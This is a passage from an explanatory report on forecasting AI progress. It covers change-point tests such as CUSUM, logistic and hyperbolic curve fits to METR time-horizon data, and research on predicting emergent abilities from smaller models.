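| 7 | 114 | 117 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 8 | 116 | 124 | 4.0 | 6.5 |

The alarm goes off in quarter 8, a year after the change. The lucky score in quarter 2 would have set off the slope rule, because a rise from 102, on the trend line, to 107 in one quarter is 2.5 times the old pace. It raised the CUSUM total to only 1, and the next score brought the total back to zero.

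Raising the threshold h makes false alarms rarer but delays detection. With h = 2, quarterly scores give a false alarm about once in 10 years, and the chart detects this change of pace after two to three quarters on average. With h = 5, false alarms come about once in 230 years, and detection takes three to four quarters. The higher threshold adds little delay because a change of pace moves the scores further from the old trend every quarter. A one-time jump doesn't grow in this way, so with h = 4, a jump of 2 points would take about eight quarters to detect.

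These figures are too optimistic for AI because they assume that the analyst knows the old trend exactly and that errors are independent. If the old trend is estimated from 12 quarterly scores, the extended line is typically wrong by about 1.7 points a year later, and the error keeps growing. The CUSUM adds that error to its total every quarter, so false alarms would be far more common than once in 230 years. Errors that persist from one model to the next have a similar effect.

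Anterola and colleagues recommend fitting the baseline trend to a fixed period rather than refitting it as scores arrive. Refitting would keep the line close to the data, but the line could steepen along with a gradual acceleration, and the rule might then never report a break, however fast progress became.

### Tests that allow constant checking

A CUSUM will eventually give a false alarm if it runs for long enough. In *Monitoring Structural Change*, Chu, Stinchcombe and White (1996) designed tests that limit the total risk of a false alarm. The analyst fits a model to an initial period without breaks, then compares the accumulated forecast errors with a boundary that widens over time. The boundary widens just fast enough that, if no break occurs, the chance of ever crossing it stays at 5 percent. Late breaks take longer to detect because the boundary is wider by then. The guarantee also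 requires a long initial period, which few AI series have.

More recent *anytime-valid* tests work like a bet against the old trend. The analyst starts with a stake of 1. After each new score, the analyst multiplies the stake by the score's probability under a chosen alternative, divided by its probability under the old trend. If nothing has changed, the stake doesn't grow on average, and by a theorem of Jean Ville, it has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching 20. An analyst who raises the alarm only when the stake reaches 20 can therefore check after every score and stop at any time, while keeping the false-alarm risk to at most 5 percent.

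If the alternative puts scores one standard deviation above the old trend, each score z multiplies the stake by e^(z − 0.5). In the run above, the stake falls to 0.22 by quarter 5, recovers to 4.5 by quarter 7 and reaches 148 in quarter 8, well past 20. The logarithm of the stake is the CUSUM without the reset at zero, so the stake has to recover from early losses before the test can detect a later change. The *e-detectors* of Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo avoid this by starting a new bet at every date, and they limit the average frequency of false alarms instead of the total risk of one.

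### Delays that no test removes

The delay for each of these methods is counted from when a score becomes available, which may be long after the model was trained. The first of the unreleased Anthropic models in METR's assessment finished training in July, according to The Indian Express, more than three months before METR published its results on 5 November. Until then, even a perfect test based on public scores would have had no data on these models.

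Anterola and colleagues would prefer to date models by when they become available inside the company, but this date is often secret. They also warn that a company could delay a release to avoid crossing a threshold, in which case outside auditors might have to measure the models earlier. Their rule adds a further delay because it measures progress the company made before the newest model could help with research. The pace may already be higher by the time the alarm goes off.

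Evaluation takes time too. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, and its report came out 13 months after the start of the acceleration it described. Thezvi writes that an Anthropic system card (a company's technical report on a new model) had put the speed-up at 1.5 or more about six weeks before that report. This warning was less precise than METR's but gave readers more time.

The newest scores are also the most likely to change. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of new benchmarks, because few models have done well on them yet. A model that does well on such a benchmark could look more capable than it is until more results arrive, which might cause a false alarm. To learn how a rule would have performed in practice, analysts need to test it on the scores as they stood at each date, not on today's revised scores.

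If each score in the CUSUM run were dated to the end of the model's training, a three-month wait for release and a month of testing would delay the alarm from 12 months after the change to 16. By then, capability would be about 14 months ahead of the old trend.

### Acting on a weak alarm

If an alarm has a 21 percent chance of reflecting a real acceleration, a precaution is worth taking when its benefit in that case would be at least five times the burden it imposes. Extra tests or a request for a company's unreleased scores could easily meet that standard. A long halt to development would be much harder to justify on this evidence alone. Ho and colleagues likewise recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate and combining it with other evidence.

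The most useful follow-up evidence has different sources of error from the original signal. Company revenue, which Todd tracks, has its own distortions but doesn't depend on benchmark design. Staff opinion is less useful. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that employees in informal polls at Anthropic estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, but that METR considered this very weak evidence. Respondents put little effort into their answers, and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor.

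A later model can also help, though it may not settle the question. Opus 4.7's return to the old trend seemed to be evidence against a lasting speed-up from Mythos Preview. But a comment on *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview, pointed out that if Anthropic had trained Opus 4.7 to imitate Mythos, Opus 4.7 might have stayed on the trend only because of Mythos.

Decision-makers may be able to respond to an acceleration before they know what caused it. Anterola and colleagues argue that faster progress could justify extra safety measures whatever its cause, because it brings other risks from AI closer. A surge in computing power would leave defenders with as little time to prepare as automated research would.

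It helps to agree on the rule and the response before the data arrive, and to use more than one cutoff. Anthropic's policy applies if the company observes or expects a doubled rate of progress that it can plausibly attribute largely to automation. METR's figure of 1.97 for August 2026, which Brinsa reports, fell short of a doubling by far less than the uncertainty in the estimate. If METR's later interval for growth in Anthropic's index, 1.5 to 2.8, is read as a range of probabilities, it implies roughly a 40 percent chance that the pace had more than doubled and a 97 percent chance that it had risen by at least half. A first set of precautions triggered at 1.5 would already have been in effect, but whether a single trigger at 2 was met would have depended largely on noise.

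## Can a curve fitted to past progress foretell a speed-up or a plateau?

Even a fast alarm goes off only after a change has begun. To predict a change beforehand, forecasters sometimes fit a curve whose formula includes a turning point and read off the date. They usually choose either the logistic curve, an S-shape (sigmoid) that levels off at a ceiling, or the hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a finite date. Both can closely match a steadily doubling series for years.

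### What early data leave open

The formula for a logistic curve is

h = L/(1 + exp(−k(t − t₀)))

Here h could be a time horizon, L is its ceiling and k is its early growth rate. The midpoint, t₀, is the date when h reaches half the ceiling and its yearly gains stop getting larger. Well before that date, the exponential term is much larger than 1, so the curve is nearly

h ≈ L·exp(k(t − t₀)) = exp(kt + ln L − kt₀)

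Well before its midpoint, a logistic curve with ceiling L, growth rate k and midpoint t₀ is approximately exponential. On a logarithmic chart, this early part is close to a straight line with slope k and height ln L − kt₀ at t = 0. The slope and height aren't enough to determine both L and t₀. For example, doubling the ceiling and moving the midpoint later by one doubling time leaves the early curve almost unchanged.

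All five curves in the table start at one minute and double about every six months until year 3. The figures are in minutes and rounded.

| Year | Exponential | Logistic, ceiling 1,024 | Logistic, ceiling 16,384 | Hyperbola, infinite in year 24 | Hyperbola, infinite in year 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 16 | 15.8 | 16.0 | 15.0 | 14.0 |
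| 3 | 64 | 60 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| 4 | 256 | 205 | 252 | 292 | 351 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 512 | 964 | 1,450 | 2,420 |
| 6 | 4,096 | 819 | 3,277 | 7,780 | 22,500 |
| 7 | 16,384 | 964 | 8,192 | 46,200 | 314,000 |

Up to year 3, every curve stays within 14 percent of the exponential, while METR's estimate for a single model can easily be off by a factor of two. By year 7, the highest curve is more than 300 times the lowest.

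A coming plateau is also hard to detect early. Three doubling times before its midpoint, a logistic curve is only 11 percent below the exponential. At the midpoint it is 50 percent below, which is still no more than the usual error for one model. METR gives a similar reason for not fitting logistic curves to its data, which is that small differences in the early part of the curve can lead to very different ceilings.

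The growth rate is known much more precisely than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons while allowing for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, although a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

### Curves that reach infinity

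A hyperbola has the form h = A/(t₁ − t)^q and becomes infinite at date t₁. Its growth rate is q/(t₁ − t), so the time left until t₁ is q divided by the current growth rate. A series that doubles every six months has a growth rate of 1.39 a year, so t₁ is less than nine months away if q is 1 and more than seven years away if q is 10.

To estimate q, the analyst has to measure how much faster each doubling is than the one before. Each doubling of h raises the growth rate by about 5 percent on the table's hyperbola that ends in year 12, and by about 2 percent on the one that ends in year 24. These two curves never differ by more than 8 percent in the first three years, yet they reach infinity 12 years apart. Hyperbolas fitted to long-run economic growth have the same weakness.

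An AI could have an infinite time horizon if it succeeded at least half the time on tasks of every length. METR therefore sees a good argument that horizons will eventually grow faster than exponentially, but it has little data on how strong this effect will be. In the AI Futures timelines model, a prominent forecast, changing one parameter for this effect moves the predicted arrival of an AI that can automate coding from 2028 to 2050.

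### A plateau dated to June 2025

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a logistic curve to METR's time horizons for 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The best fit put the curve's midpoint at 6 June 2025, eight months before they published.

They said they wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own, and they called continued exponential growth plausible. They also claimed, more strongly, that the data do not support exponential growth even in the short term. *Position*, the version for the machine-learning conference ICML, repeats that claim and calls for more rigorous ways to evaluate AI forecasts.

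A logistic curve's ceiling is twice its height at the midpoint. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's estimates as 1 hour 32 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, and 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4, released in July. A curve with its midpoint between those two estimates in June would level off between about 3 hours and 3 hours 40 minutes.

Later models soon exceeded this ceiling. METR estimates a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. Both estimates use METR's enlarged task suite, which raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55 percent. Raising the ceiling by the same proportion gives at most 5.7 hours, which is just above the low end of the interval for Opus 4.6 (5 hours) but well below the low end for Mythos Preview (8.5 hours). The fitted plateau was therefore wrong, though a logistic curve with a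 higher ceiling and a later midpoint could also fit the new models.

The long-run exponential was closer than the plateau, but it was also too low because growth had sped up. Doubling every seven months from GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025 gives about 5 hours by April 2026, or about 8 hours on the enlarged suite.

### Why the newest models decided the fit

Ge and colleagues fitted a logistic curve by minimising squared errors in raw time. GPT-4's horizon is about 4 minutes and GPT-5's is about 137 minutes, so a curve that predicts half the true horizon for each is off by 2 minutes for GPT-4 and 68.5 minutes for GPT-5. The squared errors are 4 and about 4,700, so the same proportional mistake counts more than a thousand times as much for GPT-5. The two mistakes would count equally if the errors were measured in log time.

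The five models released in 2025 therefore largely determined the fit, and the ten earlier ones had little effect. The time horizons of those five, measured in minutes, rose almost linearly. A logistic curve is straightest around its midpoint, so the best fit put the midpoint among these five models.

Giving the newest models so much weight also makes the result sensitive to the next one. The 15 models do not include Claude Opus 4.5, which METR added to its chart in December 2025 with an estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes. The fitted curve would have missed that estimate by at least 69 minutes, and the square of that error is more than ten times the total squared error for all 15 models. Including Opus 4.5 would have moved the fitted plateau, but it could not have ruled out a plateau, because the interval around its estimate runs from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

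Ge and colleagues reported a mean squared error of 27 for their logistic curve and 340 for METR's exponential. These correspond to typical errors of about 5 and 18 minutes, a small difference compared with the uncertainty in the recent horizons. METR had also fitted its exponential to log time, so judging it in raw time puts it at a disadvantage. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and that they measured the errors on the models they used for fitting. Scoring curves on later data, as Epoch AI did with its eight candidates, is more informative.

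Valentin2026's post *Hyperbolic trend with upcoming singularity fits METR* reported that a hyperbola fit the horizons much better than an exponential, with a total squared error of 0.21 against 1.29. In *Hyperbolic model fits METR capabilities estimate worse than exponential model*, gjm pointed out the same mismatch in this comparison, since Valentin2026 had fitted the hyperbola to the raw horizons and the exponential to their logarithms. When gjm fitted the exponential to the raw horizons, its error fell to 0.11, lower than the hyperbola's. The exponential also did better when both were fitted to the logarithms, and Valentin2026 accepted the correction. gjm found two other curves that fit the past about as well as the exponential, one predicting much faster growth and the other much slower.

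### A chain of breakthroughs

Ge and colleagues also offered a reason to expect a plateau, and it is more useful than their fitted date. In their view, language models improved first because developers used more data and larger models, and then because they trained models to reason. They express this as

h = γ₁·b·(1 + γ₂·r)

where b is the quality of the base model and r is the quality of its reasoning, which is zero for models without it. Each follows its own logistic curve, and γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes. The estimated midpoints were 21 November 2024 for base models and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The reasoning midpoint is more than six months after the last model in the data, so it depends on exactly the kind of extrapolation that early data can't support.

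This two-part model stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levelled off. In its update that November, METR found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America. Naam reports slower growth for real work inside OpenAI, but that is not a plateau either.

A theorem in the same paper describes what happens when many technologies multiply each other's effects. It takes n logistic curves with ceilings of 1 and evenly spaced midpoints:

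f(x) = σ(x − α) · σ(x − 2α) · … · σ(x − nα), with α at least 2

Before the first midpoint, each factor grows roughly like e^x, so the product grows like e^(nx). When a technology passes its midpoint, its factor levels off and the overall growth rate drops by about one. With ten technologies, the first to level off lowers the rate only from 10 to 9, which noise could easily hide. After the last midpoint, f stays between 1/4 and 1.

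The theorem's curve can slow down but never speed up, because even technologies far from maturity contribute their full growth rate from the start. It therefore can't reproduce the acceleration of 2024. The two-part formula can, because reasoning adds nothing until it is introduced.

Suppose instead that each breakthrough multiplies the horizon by 16 over two years, and that a new one arrives whenever the previous one is exhausted. The horizon then doubles every six months on average until the breakthroughs run out. The curve looks the same during the last breakthrough as during the earlier ones. Ge and colleagues conclude that forecasters need to judge whether another advance as large as reasoning is coming, and that this takes knowledge of the field.

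Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* describes how airspeed records rose through a chain of technologies, each with its own limit. Jets replaced propellers, and the record eventually stopped at about 3,500 km/h because nobody had enough reason to pay for the next technology. The post also gives examples of plateaus predicted too early. Forecasters repeatedly expected growth in solar power to level off, and the United Nations repeatedly expected falling birth rates to stabilise. These examples were chosen because the forecasts failed, so they don't show how often such forecasts are wrong.

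### An epidemic's peak

Epidemics should be easier to forecast, because scientists know how infections spread and that the number of people who can catch a disease is limited. *Predictability* (Castro, Ares and colleagues, 2020) tested this with a model of contagion under lockdown. They fitted it to Spain's daily count of active COVID-19 cases up to 29 March 2020, about two weeks into a strict lockdown, when growth was already slowing. They used the logarithms of the counts, so late observations did not dominate as they did in the fit that dated AI's midpoint to June 2025.

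The model matched the past well, but its 95 percent range for the future included both a flattening curve and continued exponential growth. It gave only a 26 percent chance that the lockdown would produce a peak, and cases peaked around 18 April. Spain had tightened the lockdown on 30 March, which no curve fitted to the earlier data could have taken into account, so the forecast was not necessarily wrong.

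Small differences in the model's parameters can reverse its prediction. With the values Castro and colleagues used in a simulation, infections keep growing if 0.7 percent of confined people leave confinement each day, but eventually fall if 0.3 percent do. Case counts from the growing phase can't determine that rate precisely enough to tell which will happen. Even when Castro and colleagues fitted the model to error-free data from the model itself, a wide range of futures remained possible, and adding more days of data did not always narrow that range.

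They also warn against treating a slowdown as a sign of a coming peak, because growth may only be shifting to a slower exponential rate. A few disappointing AI releases would be equally ambiguous. AI forecasters are in a weaker position than epidemiologists because they have no agreed equations for how AI progress produces more progress.

### When a curve can inform

A fitted curve becomes much more useful if the analyst knows the ceiling from another source. For a logistic curve with a known L,

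ln(h/(L − h)) = k(t − t₀)

so the left side plotted against time is a straight line that crosses zero at the midpoint. Scores on a fixed test have such a ceiling, at or slightly below 100 percent. If the best model scores 20 percent and its odds of a right answer double every six months, the odds go from 1 to 4 to even in a year, and the score reaches 50 percent. This can predict when a test will stop being useful, but not when AI will stop improving. Time horizons have no known ceiling.

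Measuring the mechanism behind a trend can also supply the missing information. An engineer could have calculated a jet's top speed without a chart of speed records. In AI, a developer that knows what share of its training budget goes to reinforcement learning can estimate when further increases will become expensive. To forecast hyperbolic growth, researchers need to measure how much each gain in capability speeds up research, after allowing for later gains being harder to find. They have to measure this separately from the capability curve, because many combinations of parameters can fit the same curve.

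Astral Codex Ten suggests Lindy's law as a default when the mechanism behind a trend is unknown. Under this law, a trend will typically last about as long again as it already has. The chance that it lasts another s years is its age divided by the sum of its age and s. A trend that began in 2019 and is seven years old therefore has a 22 percent chance of ending within two years. If the trend is instead dated from the speed-up of 2024, it is only about two years old and the chance is about 50 percent. The law also can't be used to predict whether the change would be a speed-up or a plateau.

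## Can a sudden ability be predicted from earlier or smaller models?

Curves fitted to capabilities over time don't predict the next change in trend, so some researchers look for signs of a coming ability in weaker models. Developers usually train small models before a large one. If the small models sometimes succeed at a task, a developer may be able to work out how large a model must be to succeed regularly.

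### Abilities that appear with size

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) argued that some abilities can't be predicted by extrapolating from smaller models. They called an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On tasks that test such an ability, performance stays near random guessing as models grow, then rises steeply. For example, GPT-3 models scored close to zero on an arithmetic test until they reached 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and Google's LaMDA models did so until they reached 68 billion.

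The reason for a failure could also be hard to identify. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance at judging the meaning of a word in context, and its developers suggested that the model's architecture might be at fault. Google's PaLM later beat chance without the architectural change they had suggested, but only at 540 billion parameters. The size at which an ability appears also depends on how developers train the model. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Gopher needed 280 billion parameters to do clearly better than guessing, while Chinchilla needed only 70 billion with about the same amount of computation.

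### How scoring can create a jump

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) replied that many of these jumps come from the scoring rule. Suppose a task has ten steps and a model gets each step right independently with probability p. If only a fully correct answer counts, the success rate is p¹⁰.

| Accuracy per step | Average steps correct | Whole task correct |
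|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 60% | 6 | 0.6% |
| 70% | 7 | 3% |
| 80% | 8 | 11% |
| 90% | 9 | 35% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 90% |

As models improve at a task with many steps, partial credit rises steadily, but success on the whole task stays near zero and then climbs fast. A test with few questions exaggerates the contrast. For example, if a task has ten independent steps and a model gets each one right 50 percent of the time, it would fail every question on a 100-question test about nine times in ten.

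Schaeffer and colleagues checked this explanation on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they counted wrong digits instead of accepting only perfect answers, the jumps became gradual improvements. When they kept the strict rule but added many more questions, even the smallest model scored above chance. They also deliberately created a jump in image-recognition networks, whose accuracy on single images rose smoothly with size. When a network scored only if it labeled every image in a group correctly, an ability seemed to appear suddenly.

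On BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, over 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit. That figure alone is weak evidence that the scoring caused the jumps, because it doesn't show how common the two rules were among abilities that improved gradually. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a better check by rescoring LaMDA's existing answers to multiple-choice questions. The jumps disappeared when they gave credit for the probability that the model assigned to the right option.

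However, people often need the whole task done. A company that wants a payment processed gains little if the model gets nine steps out of ten right, so a rise in full success from 11 to 90 percent is a real change in what the company can use the model for. Wei and colleagues had already noted that strict scoring can hide gradual gains. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that larger models assigned more probability to the right answers even while accuracy stayed flat. But they pointed out that this does not explain why accuracy eventually rises sharply or predict the model size at which it will.

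Some jumps also remain when the scoring rule changes. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell, Wallace and colleagues scored the probability that models assigned to the right answer, and still found emergence on MMLU and on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning. Schaeffer and colleagues claimed only that some reported cases are artefacts, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness as contested.

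On this argument, a forecaster would track the error rate per step. If that rate starts at 20 percent and halves every year, success on the ten-step task rises from 11 percent to 35, 60 and then 78 percent over three years, which the forecaster could calculate in advance. The calculation depends on errors being independent. A model that gets every step right on nine tasks in ten, and every step wrong on the tenth, also has 90 percent accuracy per step, but it completes 90 percent of the tasks instead of 35 percent.

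### Measuring very small success rates

Forecasters can avoid that assumption by measuring success on the whole task, if they can detect very low rates. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024) do this by drawing random answers from a model until one or two pass an automatic check. The estimated success rate is the number of passes divided by the number of attempts, so one pass in 50,000 attempts gives 0.002 percent. They make at most around 100,000 attempts per question.

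The next step is to link the success rate P to the number of parameters N. The probability of a correct answer is the product of the probabilities of its *tokens*, the words or word fragments that a model produces one at a time. Larger models assign higher probabilities to the right tokens, and the remaining shortfall, measured as a logarithm, shrinks roughly as a power of model size. Adding up the shortfalls over all the tokens gives

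P = exp(−cN^(−α))

where the analyst estimates c and α from the small models. Under this formula, each tenfold increase in size shrinks the logarithm of P by the same proportion. Suppose that a model with 100 million parameters succeeds once in 100,000 attempts (10⁻⁵) and one with a billion succeeds once in 1,000 (10⁻³). The exponent has shrunk from 5 to 3, a factor of 0.6. At 10 billion parameters it would be 1.8, a success rate of 1.6 percent, and at 100 billion it would be 1.08, or 8 percent. An ordinary test with 100 questions would usually show zero for both of the small models.

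Hu and colleagues trained models of one design with between 30 million and 2.4 billion parameters. Using only the smaller ones, they predicted the largest model's score on a programming test with an error of 0.05 percent. The forecast was very accurate but covered only a small increase in scale. The next-largest model had 1.5 billion parameters, and since training data grew in proportion to model size, the largest took only about 2.6 times as much computation to train.

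The method also works poorly on multiple-choice tests, where lucky guesses hide small real gains. On some tasks, performance improved smoothly but faster with size than the formula allows, which Hu and colleagues call *accelerated emergence*. A forecast from the small models would have been too low for these tasks.

### From standard benchmarks to harder tasks

Training a series of models is expensive, so *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) used 77 models that others had already released, from 21 families such as Llama 2 and Qwen. Three weighted combinations of the models' scores on eight standard benchmarks captured about 97 percent of the variation among models. The first resembles general ability, the second emphasises mathematics and programming, and the third mainly reflects programming. Ruan and colleagues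 then fitted an S-shaped curve that converts a model's three combined scores into its expected result on a harder task.

Ruan and colleagues tested the curve by fitting it to the 47 models trained with no more computation than the smallest Llama 2 model, then predicting the results of the other 30. The largest of those used 75 times as much computation as the cutoff. The tasks included four that Wei and colleagues had listed as emergent: subtraction, multiplication, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. For the arithmetic tasks, Ruan and colleagues lowered the cutoff to a quarter of its original value, because too many of the weaker models were already nearly perfect. Even when the models used for fitting were only slightly better than chance, the curves often predicted where performance would rise from near chance to a high level. Their errors were much smaller than those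 of forecasts based on training computation, which some model families use much more efficiently than others.

Ruan and colleagues also published their formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September on 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B. The forecasts for the emergent tasks held up well. One forecast for mathematics problems that models answered without writing out their reasoning was somewhat off but followed the general trend. This test is stronger evidence than one on old models, because nobody could have adjusted the formulas to fit the new results.

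However, the formulas need the new model's own scores on the standard benchmarks, so the 75-fold range does not show how far ahead they can predict. A developer could use the method to estimate how a finished model will do on slow or costly tests. Predicting what a model will do before training it would also require a separate forecast of its standard scores. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance* found that training computation predicts aggregate scores moderately well, and any error in the forecast scores would carry over into the formulas' predictions.

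### Fine-tuning a weaker model

*Fine-tuning* means training an existing model further on a particular kind of task. Snell and colleagues found that fine-tuning makes an ability appear in weaker models than it otherwise would, and that with more fine-tuning data, it appears in even weaker ones. They used this to predict when models would gain the ability without fine-tuning.

They measure a model's general strength by its *loss*, the average penalty for assigning low probability to the next token of ordinary text. A lower loss L means a stronger model. They describe performance on a task as

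performance = A·max(E − L, 0) + B

so performance stays at its floor, B, until the loss falls below the emergence point E, and then rises at rate A. The emergence point depends on D, the number of fine-tuning examples:

E = k(ln D)^α + C

Snell and colleagues took saved versions of a model with 3 billion parameters from different stages of its training and fine-tuned each on different amounts of data. They estimated k, α and C from the results, then reduced D to the handful of examples a user might include in a prompt. With these values, the formula gives the loss at which an ordinary model should acquire the ability. They compared this prediction with the loss at which the ability actually emerged in models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, which they had left out of the fit.

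With all the data from the 3-billion-parameter model, the predictions for four tests fell within 0.1 *nats* (the unit of loss) of the true point. Snell and colleagues then removed the strongest saved versions to see how early they could have made a successful forecast.

| Test | Subject | Lead in training computation |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Broad knowledge | 4.3-fold |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 3.9-fold |
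| CoLA | Grammar | 2.3-fold |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday reasoning | 1.9-fold |

If the computation used to train leading models grew fourfold a year, these leads would give between about six months and a year of notice. They are slightly optimistic, because each is based on the earliest forecast that succeeded, and on GSM8K a later forecast with more data narrowly failed.

The tolerance of 0.1 nats is also loose for large models. In a trial with Meta's LLaMA 2 models, Snell and colleagues estimated that an improvement of about 0.15 nats would require going from 70 billion to 325 billion parameters. At that scale, an error of 0.1 nats could throw off the predicted size by a factor of almost three. The same error matters less for small models, whose loss falls faster as they grow.

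The LLaMA 2 trial used APPS, a difficult programming test on which even the 70-billion-parameter model solved only 0.16 percent of problems. The method predicted that the ability would emerge at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. No one can check this prediction, because it applies to a larger model trained on the same data, and Meta trained its later models on much more data.

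### Behaviour too rare to appear in tests

A finished model can also surprise its developer, because a behaviour that never occurs in thousands of test questions may occur among billions of real ones. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate how likely each test question is to trigger an unwanted behaviour, such as help with making a dangerous chemical. They study how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of questions. Their method uses extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics engineers use to estimate the size of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records.

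The pattern resembles that of Hu and colleagues, with the number of questions in place of model size. Suppose the riskiest of 100 questions triggers the behaviour once in a million attempts (10⁻⁶), and the riskiest of 1,000 triggers it once in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4. If it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of questions, the riskiest of a million questions will trigger the behaviour in 6.5 percent of attempts.

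Jones and colleagues could forecast several kinds of behaviour for up to 1,000 times as many questions as they had tested. These forecasts cover heavier use of the same model, not the abilities of the next one. The forecasts also depend on real questions resembling the test questions, so people who deliberately search for a weakness may find it much sooner than predicted.

### Why forecasts from small models often fail

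The successful examples cover few tasks, and researchers mostly chose tasks on which larger models were already known to succeed. Such tests can't show how often a method would predict an ability that never appears. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined existing data on a wider set of tasks and found predictable improvement in only 39 percent of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely alter the pattern of improvement.

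Training data is another source of error. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) notes that developers increasingly train models on material resembling the tests. The models don't see the actual questions, so this isn't cheating, but it makes abilities appear in smaller models. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave all models the same task-related training, apparent cases of emergence gradually faded. Snell and colleagues use the same effect to make predictions. Because of this effect, a developer can also invalidate a forecast by adding test-like material to the next model's training data.

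A model's abilities also depend partly on chance. Training starts from random numbers set by a *seed*, and two runs that differ only in their seed can end with different abilities. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) examined repeated training runs of Pythia, a series of small open models. Some of the smallest models learned to continue a repeated sequence, while others of the same size never did. With 160 million parameters or more, all ten runs succeeded. *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities* also found that the seed could determine whether improvement looked steady or sudden on a task that required models to handle longer inputs.

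Suppose a training run has a 20 percent chance of producing an ability at one model size and an 80 percent chance at the next. The average over many runs rises gradually, but a company that trains one model of each size has a 64 percent chance that the smaller model lacks the ability and the larger one has it. Even a perfect forecast from smaller models could give that company only the probability that its next model will have the ability.

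A forecaster who can look inside a model during training may do better. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 very small models that differed only in their seeds, and recorded when each learned to continue a sequence that had appeared earlier in the text. This happened between steps 5,650 and 7,400 of training. A component that attends to the previous token always formed first, giving a median warning of 975 steps, about 15 percent of the training run. Howe used 15 of the runs to set a prediction interval 300 steps wide, which contained the actual step in all 15 of the others. A rule based on the loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning.

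Howe also tried to make the rule fail by using an artificial language in which attending to the previous token was useful for another reason. The rule gave a false alarm in all ten runs designed to prevent the ability from developing. Requiring an early sign in the model's behaviour as well removed the false alarms. The method therefore depends on knowing how an ability works inside a model, which researchers rarely know for complex abilities. Howe's models also had only two layers.

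### Has anyone predicted a frontier ability before release?

OpenAI came closest to predicting a sudden ability with its work on GPT-4. Before it finished training the model, it used much smaller models to forecast how well GPT-4 would solve a set of programming problems. Snell and colleagues note that this forecast spanned a 1,000-fold difference in training computation, far more than their own, but that the smaller models could already do the task to some extent. OpenAI therefore predicted how much an existing ability would improve, not when a new one would appear. According to Hu and colleagues, OpenAI did not disclose its method and acknowledged that some abilities remained unpredictable.

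Ruan and colleagues fitted a curve using only weaker models and closely predicted GPT-4's results on two tests of multi-step tasks. However, they did this more than a year after GPT-4's release and needed its scores on other benchmarks. None of the methods described here has forecast, before a model's release, an ability that earlier frontier models lacked.

These methods would probably also have missed the jump that came with reasoning models in 2024. Snell and colleagues assume that a model's loss on ordinary text determines its abilities, and they warn that their formulas may not transfer to models trained in other ways. Ruan and colleagues left the effect of using more computation per answer to future work. Reasoning models were trained differently and used more computation per answer, so earlier models gave little basis for estimating how these changes would affect ability.

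Finally, each method requires a named task and a way to score it. Wei and colleagues note that language models can perform many tasks that developers didn't explicitly train them for, and that probably nobody knows the full range. The methods therefore can't forecast an ability that no one has thought to test, even if it is developing smoothly.

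## Are there warning signs before a shift begins?

Forecasts from smaller models cover only abilities that someone has thought to test. Another approach is to look for signs that some kind of shift is near. Ecologists and climate scientists look for these signs in how a measurement fluctuates over time. AI analysts more often watch what drives progress, such as computing power and the amount of research that AI does.

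### Slower recovery from shocks

A marble in a bowl rolls back to the bottom after a push. If the bowl slowly gets flatter, the marble takes longer to return, and eventually a small push sends it over the edge. In *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*, Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues (2009) argued that lakes, climates and financial markets may behave similarly near a *tipping point*, a threshold beyond which a system moves to a different state. The slower recovery is called *critical slowing down*.

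In the simplest model,

x(t) = φ·x(t − 1) + shock

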